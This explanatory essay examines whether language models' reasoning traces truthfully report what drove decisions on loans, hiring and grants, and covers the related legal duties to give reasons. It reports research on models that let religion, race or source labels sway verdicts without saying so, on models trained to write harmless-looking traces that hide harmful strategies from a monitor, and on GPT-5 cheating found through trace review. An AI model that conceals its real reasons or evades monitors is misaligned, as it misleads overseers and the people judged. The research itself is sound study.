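### Hiring and lending

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for factors that influence models' decisions about people but don't appear in the models' stated reasons. Seven models decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students. A language model suggested factors that might matter, then produced two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without.

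If b applications succeed only with the factor, c succeed only without it, and there are n applications in total, the size of the effect is

Δ = (b − c) / n

A factor counted as hidden if its effect was statistically significant and the model cited it in its reasoning trace in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. In one trace it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem, and in the other it wrote that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither trace cited religion as a reason.

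A single pair like this could be due to chance, because a model can answer the same application differently on two attempts. But over 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. For example, 220 changes in their favour and 128 against would produce this effect. When the decision changed, Claude cited religion in its reasoning traces only 12.4% of the time.

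In hiring, several models favoured women or candidates whose names suggested they were Black, usually by about 3 to 5 points, without citing gender or race often enough to exceed the limit. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points. The other six models cited the language too often for it to count as hidden. In the résumé experiment by Macar and colleagues, a sentence about a candidate being bilingual had the opposite effect. However, they tested a different model and changed the trace rather than the résumé.

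Across the three tasks, a third of the factors the method detected had uncertain effects, with 95% intervals that included zero. The method also produced some unlikely applicants, such as a Hindu named Miguel Garcia, and a model might react to the unusual combination rather than to the religion.

Checking a model's stated reasons against the application would not reveal a factor those reasons omit. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, checks whether a model's assessments agree with the résumé, but acknowledges that this check cannot establish whether the assessments reflect the model's internal computation. A rationale could list a candidate's qualifications accurately even if the candidate's name had decided the outcome.

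### Labels that influence judge models

Judge models' explanations also leave out influences on their verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini compare pairs of answers, each labeled with a date or source. The experimenters then swapped the labels without changing the answers, so a judge that considered only the content should have given the same verdict.

Both judges favoured answers labelled 2025 over answers labelled 1950. They also preferred answers labelled as coming from a human to those labelled as coming from a language model, and preferred both to answers labelled as coming from an unknown source. Their justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found the same preferences, and an even stronger one for answers labelled as coming from experts. Its judges almost never acknowledged the labels.

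Using such a label can be reasonable, since a recent answer to a question about current events may well be better. But someone who reads only the justification can't tell that the date affected the verdict, so they can't object to that influence.

### Missing causes and superfluous reasons

Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways an explanation can misreport a decision. It is incomplete if it omits something that influenced the decision, and unsound if it cites something that did not. The same explanation can be both. Suppose the bank's model declines the Northgate loan and gives the applicant's debts as the reason. That explanation is incomplete if the address also influenced the decision, and unsound if different debts would not have changed it.

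The experiments with hints, job candidates and labels mainly found explanations that left out causes of the decision. Including an irrelevant claim is a different fault, and it doesn't always make an explanation unsound. For example, the remark that "credit" comes from the Latin for "believe" is harmless as long as the model doesn't offer it as a reason for its decision. If the model does, the explanation is unsound when the remark had no effect on the decision, but correctly reports a very bad reason when it did.

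Each fault requires a different test. To find a missing cause, an auditor has to change parts of the application that the explanation doesn't cite. Finding a superfluous reason requires changing the parts it does cite. An auditor can find an irrelevant claim by comparing the trace with the task.

The remark about the mosque falls between these categories, because it mentions the district without giving it as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues don't count merely mentioning a factor as citing it. So if the address influenced the decision, it would still be a missing cause, even though the trace refers to the district.

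Luo and colleagues propose a way to handle causes that an explanation leaves out, without finding out which factors affected the answer. A second model removes everything from the input that the explanation doesn't credit. The first model then answers again from the shortened input, without seeing the original. In the experiment with hints, the correlation between the factors that influenced the models and those they cited rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma.

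The method depends on the second model being able to tell a reason from a passing mention. In the loan example, it should remove the address, because the deciding model only mentions the district in passing in its trace. The deciding model would then decide without knowing where the applicant lives. But if it had written that it was declining the loan because of the mosque, the address would count as a credited reason, and the method would leave it in.

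## What an irrelevant claim implies for trusting the rationale

An official who finds an irrelevant claim in a model's rationale may start to doubt the rest of it. Suppose the rationale for declining the Northgate applicant cites debts and income, and also mentions that the word "credit" comes from the Latin for "believe". The argument for doubting the debts and the income too runs as follows:

1. A rationale earns trust by reporting what moved the decision.
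2. An irrelevant claim shows that the model writes reasons it did not use.
3. A reader cannot tell which of the other reasons the model also did not use.
4. The whole rationale therefore deserves less trust.

The argument doesn't require the irrelevant claim to be false, and the remark about Latin is true. But all three premises need qualifications that affect how much trust the official should lose.

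### Trust that doesn't depend on causes

A rationale can be useful even if it doesn't report what led to the decision. Barez and colleagues describe this view, though they don't hold it, using the example of a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still use the explanation to understand and verify the diagnosis.

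Part of the loan rationale works the same way. The applicant would spend 1,200 of a 3,000 monthly income on debts, which is 40%. If the bank's limit is 35%, that is reason enough to decline. The official can check the calculation with a calculator, and it holds regardless of how the model reached its decision.

Barez and colleagues object that such explanations can lead people to trust a model too much and can hide systematic bias. Suppose the model approves applicants with the same debts who live elsewhere. Every refusal in Northgate would then have a sound argument, even though the bank was treating people there worse. Readers need to know what caused the decisions to tell whether the bank treats similar applicants alike, because checking the argument can only establish that a decision is defensible.

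### Why the claim may not be an unused reason

The model did not offer the remark about Latin as a reason. The remark shows only that the model writes sentences its answer doesn't need. The official should have expected that, because unnecessary steps are common even in solutions to maths problems. The remark stands out because a reader can see that the answer doesn't need it, so a well-informed official can learn very little from it about the rest of the trace.

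The model may also have used the claim. Writing "Lenders call this figure the debt-to-income ratio" could help the model recall the usual limit for that ratio, much as listing earlier kings helped Gemini name the tenth King of Nepal. The claim would then have contributed to the decision without being a reason for it.

The claim about Northgate's mosque is more worrying. Removing it made the model less likely to decline, so the official should trust the decision less. But the official can put more trust in the trace as evidence, because the claim points to something that may have influenced the model.

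Finally, the claim may be a slip that would not appear in another run. The official could have the model process the application 50 times. If the remark about Latin appears once, and the decision and the main reasons stay the same, the official can infer almost nothing about those reasons from it. If the model brings up the district's religious history in 30 of the 50 runs, the official should investigate whether the address affects the decision.

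### What a reader can find out

A reader who has only the text cannot tell which reasons affected the decision. Running the model again can help, depending on what the experimenter changes. Barez and colleagues cite a case in which a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after experimenters deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its trace. The model didn't need the written step, but it may still have used the fact, since models often have several ways of reaching an answer internally.

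A sentence can therefore have no effect on the decision and still report its cause correctly. If the debts had already led the model to decline before it wrote anything, deleting the sentence about them would change nothing, but that sentence would still explain the decision correctly. This weakens the inference that a sentence misreports the decision because the model would have made the same decision without it.

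To find out whether the debts mattered, the official should change the debts in the application. Testing five factors this way (income, debts, payment record, employer and address) takes 600 runs, with 100 for the original application and 100 for each changed version. A bank could probably do that for a disputed refusal but not for every application. Changing one factor at a time would also miss factors that matter only in combination.

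One bad sentence also doesn't show that the rest of a trace had no effect on the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tested this for omissions, using small Llama and Gemma models, and found that a trace that left out an important cause could still contain text the answer depended on. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. For every model, set of questions and kind of hint, at least 80% of the traces never mentioned the hint. But when the researchers replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many set-ups, and in 60% in one.

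The researchers also sampled many traces per question to see whether any of them would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 Gemma traces mentioned it was close to 90%. For the two Llama models it stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in the formatting of the examples, sampling more traces hardly raised the chance of a mention. The researchers argue that many traces that omit the hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful, and they see the rise in mentions with more traces as support for this.

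The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces would mention it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. Someone who read only one trace would still usually miss the hint. This is a reason for the official to read several traces of the same decision.

### How much trust to lose

An irrelevant claim should lower trust in a rationale only if such claims are more common in unfaithful rationales than in faithful ones. Here, a faithful rationale is one that names the main factors behind the decision. Suppose the official starts out 70% sure that a rationale is faithful. Out of 1,000 such rationales, 700 would be faithful and 300 would not.

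If irrelevant claims occur in 30% of the faithful rationales and 40% of the unfaithful ones, 210 faithful and 120 unfaithful rationales contain one. An official who finds such a claim should then be 210/330, or 64%, sure that the rationale is faithful. If the claims occur in only 10% of faithful rationales, the figure is 70/190, or 37%. In general, with F for a faithful rationale, U for an unfaithful one and C for finding an irrelevant claim,

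P(F | C) = P(F) · P(C | F) / [P(F) · P(C | F) + P(U) · P(C | U)]

All of these numbers are invented. The real rates are unknown, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Faithful rationales with an irrelevant claim | Unfaithful rationales with one | Trust after finding one | Trust after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 64% | 73% |
| 10% | 40% | 37% | 78% |
| 40% | 30% | 76% | 67% |

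In the last row, an irrelevant claim makes the rationale *more* trustworthy. This could happen if training had taught a model to write tidy traces that hide what it is doing, because a rambling trace might then be a better sign than a polished one. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Baker and colleagues in which models rewarded for traces that looked harmless to a monitor learned to write such traces while carrying out harmful strategies.

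Further irrelevant claims in the same trace should usually lower trust less than the first, because the claims are unlikely to be independent. A model that tends to add trivia will do so several times, and the official learns about this tendency from the first example. If the claims were independent, with rates of 30% and 40%, each would multiply the odds of faithfulness by 0.75, and three would bring trust down to about 50%.

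The kind of claim matters too. The remark about Latin may be about equally common in faithful and unfaithful rationales, while remarks about religion in a loan decision may be much more common in unfaithful ones. An official would ideally use a different rate for each kind of claim.

Researchers could estimate the rates by first changing the applications to establish the main causes of each decision, then sorting the rationales into faithful and unfaithful ones and counting the irrelevant claims in each group. With 200 rationales per group and observed rates of 30% and 40%, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 19 percentage points. Even a study of that size might not show whether an irrelevant claim should affect trust in a rationale a lot or hardly at all.

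### Traces as explanations and traces as evidence

Barez and colleagues think readers should distrust traces by default. They argue that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model, and that people should not treat it as an explanation without further checks. Their evidence is mostly about causes that traces leave out and errors that models correct without the correction appearing in the trace.

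Their count of papers that treat traces as explanations shows that the practice is widespread, but not that it was wrong in every case. In the July 2025 version, the practice was most common in work on autonomous systems, at 17 of 27 papers. That version included only four papers on law, too few to show much about legal uses.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reached a more hopeful conclusion in August 2025. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), researchers gave models clues to questions the models could not otherwise have answered, and tested whether an automated monitor could detect when a model used a clue. When a model had to reason in writing to use the clue, its trace almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect this.

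METR has also used traces in its own evaluations. For example, automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. This kind of monitoring can work even if some sentences don't accurately describe the model's computation, because it only has to pick up signs of the behaviour in question and can ignore a lot of irrelevant text around them.

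The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using traces for communication. They also discuss the view that the trace is part of the computation on hard tasks, and answer that faithfulness should be judged task by task. METR's finding applies only when the model needs the written reasoning to do what it does.

The loan decision probably doesn't meet that condition. A model can react to an address without writing anything down, just as the models in the hiring and lending experiments responded to names and religion without citing them. METR's result is a good reason to expect that a complicated plan to cheat would leave signs in a trace, but it is much weaker evidence that a trace would reveal a simple bias in a decision about a person. For that kind of bias, the caution of Barez and colleagues seems the better starting point.

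### Four uses of a rationale

How much an irrelevant claim costs also depends on what the reader wants the rationale for.

Predicting the next decision requires knowing which factors affect the model's decisions. An idle remark about Latin does no harm, because the official can ignore it and predict from the debts. But if the official also dismisses the claim about the mosque as trivia, they may wrongly expect the same decision for the same finances in another district.

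A rationale that reliably predicts a model's answers may still leave out what produced them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out that a trace can omit the hint behind an answer yet contain enough for an observer to predict that answer. Suppose a model refuses applicants because they are from Northgate but cites their debts. If most applicants from Northgate have high debts, the cited reason will predict refusals well until someone from Northgate applies with low debts.

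Finding errors in a rationale depends more on its argument than on what caused it. An irrelevant claim takes the official time to check, and a false one may lead the official to reject a sound decision. Errors in relevant steps can do the same. Barez and colleagues describe a trace for the triangle problem in which the model first gave the hypotenuse as 16 cm, then used the correct 13 cm without comment. Someone who followed the written steps would have got a perimeter of 33 cm, but the model's answer would still have been right. After finding an error, the official should redo the steps that depend on it before rejecting the answer. If no step depends on it, as with a mistake about the origin of a word, the error is not a reason to reject the answer.

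The applicant uses the rationale to **contest the decision**. If the refusal letter includes an irrelevant claim, she may try to disprove it instead of pointing out that one of her debts is already paid off. But the sentence about the mosque may be her best evidence that something improper happened. The bank can reasonably leave irrelevant claims out of the letter as long as it keeps the original trace, which preserves that evidence.

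**Assigning responsibility** requires knowing what went wrong and who could have prevented it. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the trace reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe the trace would look for the fault in the wrong place. An irrelevant claim can also mislead an investigation. The bank might blame the sentence about the mosque and forbid the model to mention religion, while the address continues to influence the model.

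An official who read the same sentence and signed the refusal without asking any questions ignored a warning. The official would be responsible for that failure even if later tests showed that the sentence had no influence.

### Legal duties to give reasons

In English administrative law, a public body acts unlawfully if it takes irrelevant matters into account or ignores relevant ones. The Court of Appeal set this out in the *Wednesbury* case of 1947, with the example of a teacher dismissed for having red hair. Courts in other common-law countries apply similar rules. The English rule would cover a council that used a model to decide who receives a hardship grant, but it would not normally cover a private bank's lending decisions.

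Lenders in the United States have a more specific duty. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they must give applicants the principal reasons for refusing credit or tell applicants they can ask for them. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (wording current as of August 2026).

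The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But a lender that uses a scoring system must disclose any factor that was a principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. If Northgate was a principal reason for the refusal, a letter that mentioned only debts would be inaccurate. Disclosing the district would not make the refusal lawful, since the Act separately forbids religious discrimination.

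It is less clear which part of the commentary covers a language model. The reasons given must come from the factors scored if a scoring system made the decision, or from the factors in the applicant's record that "the person making the decision" reviewed if it was made by judgment. A language model that reads an application and writes "decline" has no fixed list of scored factors, and it isn't a person. Under either part, copying reasons from the trace would not be enough unless the lender had grounds to think they were the actual reasons for the decision.

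In the European Union, the main authority is the Court of Justice's ruling of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that whoever is responsible for the decision must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used, and how, so that she can challenge the decision.

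Under the ruling, a raw reasoning trace is a poor explanation for two reasons. First, it is too long. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that, under paragraph 59, neither a complex formula nor a detailed step-by-step description is concise and intelligible enough. Second, the trace may not describe the procedure the model actually applied, and a short summary would fix only the length.

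The Court suggests a better approach, which is to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the loan, the bank could change the application, run the model again, and report that the model would have approved it with monthly debt payments of 600 instead of 900. Changing the address in the same way would show whether a different address would have changed the result, which the applicant could not learn from a trace that mentions Northgate only in passing.

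The ruling still stood in autumn 2026, but the law behind it may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal would no longer treat automated decisions as prohibited with limited exceptions. EDRi's later article, *The Digital Omnibus*, reports that a draft compromise among member states had dropped this change.

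The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the position would let organisations treat a request for personal data as excessive if they can prove "an abusive intention". The firm's example is a person who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm, so an applicant who wants to understand one refusal should be unaffected. The change is not yet law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will start once the Parliament has agreed its own position.

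### Whether an idle remark counts as a consideration

Suppose the council's model refuses a hardship grant and its trace includes the sentence about Northgate's mosque. The applicant argues that the council took an irrelevant matter into account. The council replies that the sentence was an aside and did not affect the decision.

If a consideration must affect the decision, an idle remark isn't one, because the refusal would have been the same without it. But courts usually work from the written reasons, and a judge who sees the mosque mentioned there may well infer that it mattered. The council would then need evidence that it did not. Running the model repeatedly with and without the sentence could provide some, but the council would also have to show that changing the applicant's address made no difference.

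Such evidence could also affect the outcome of the case. Since 2015, English courts have generally had to refuse a remedy when it is highly likely that the result would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. A resampling test addresses almost exactly that question, though it's uncertain how much weight a judge would give it.

The remark's importance also depends on how the council used the trace. If the council kept the trace only as a working record and an official wrote separate reasons, the remark might be only a stray note in the file. If the official adopted the trace as the council's reasons, the remark became part of them. If the official read the trace before making the final decision, the sentence about the mosque could have influenced the official even though it had no effect on the model, and no test of the model could rule that out.
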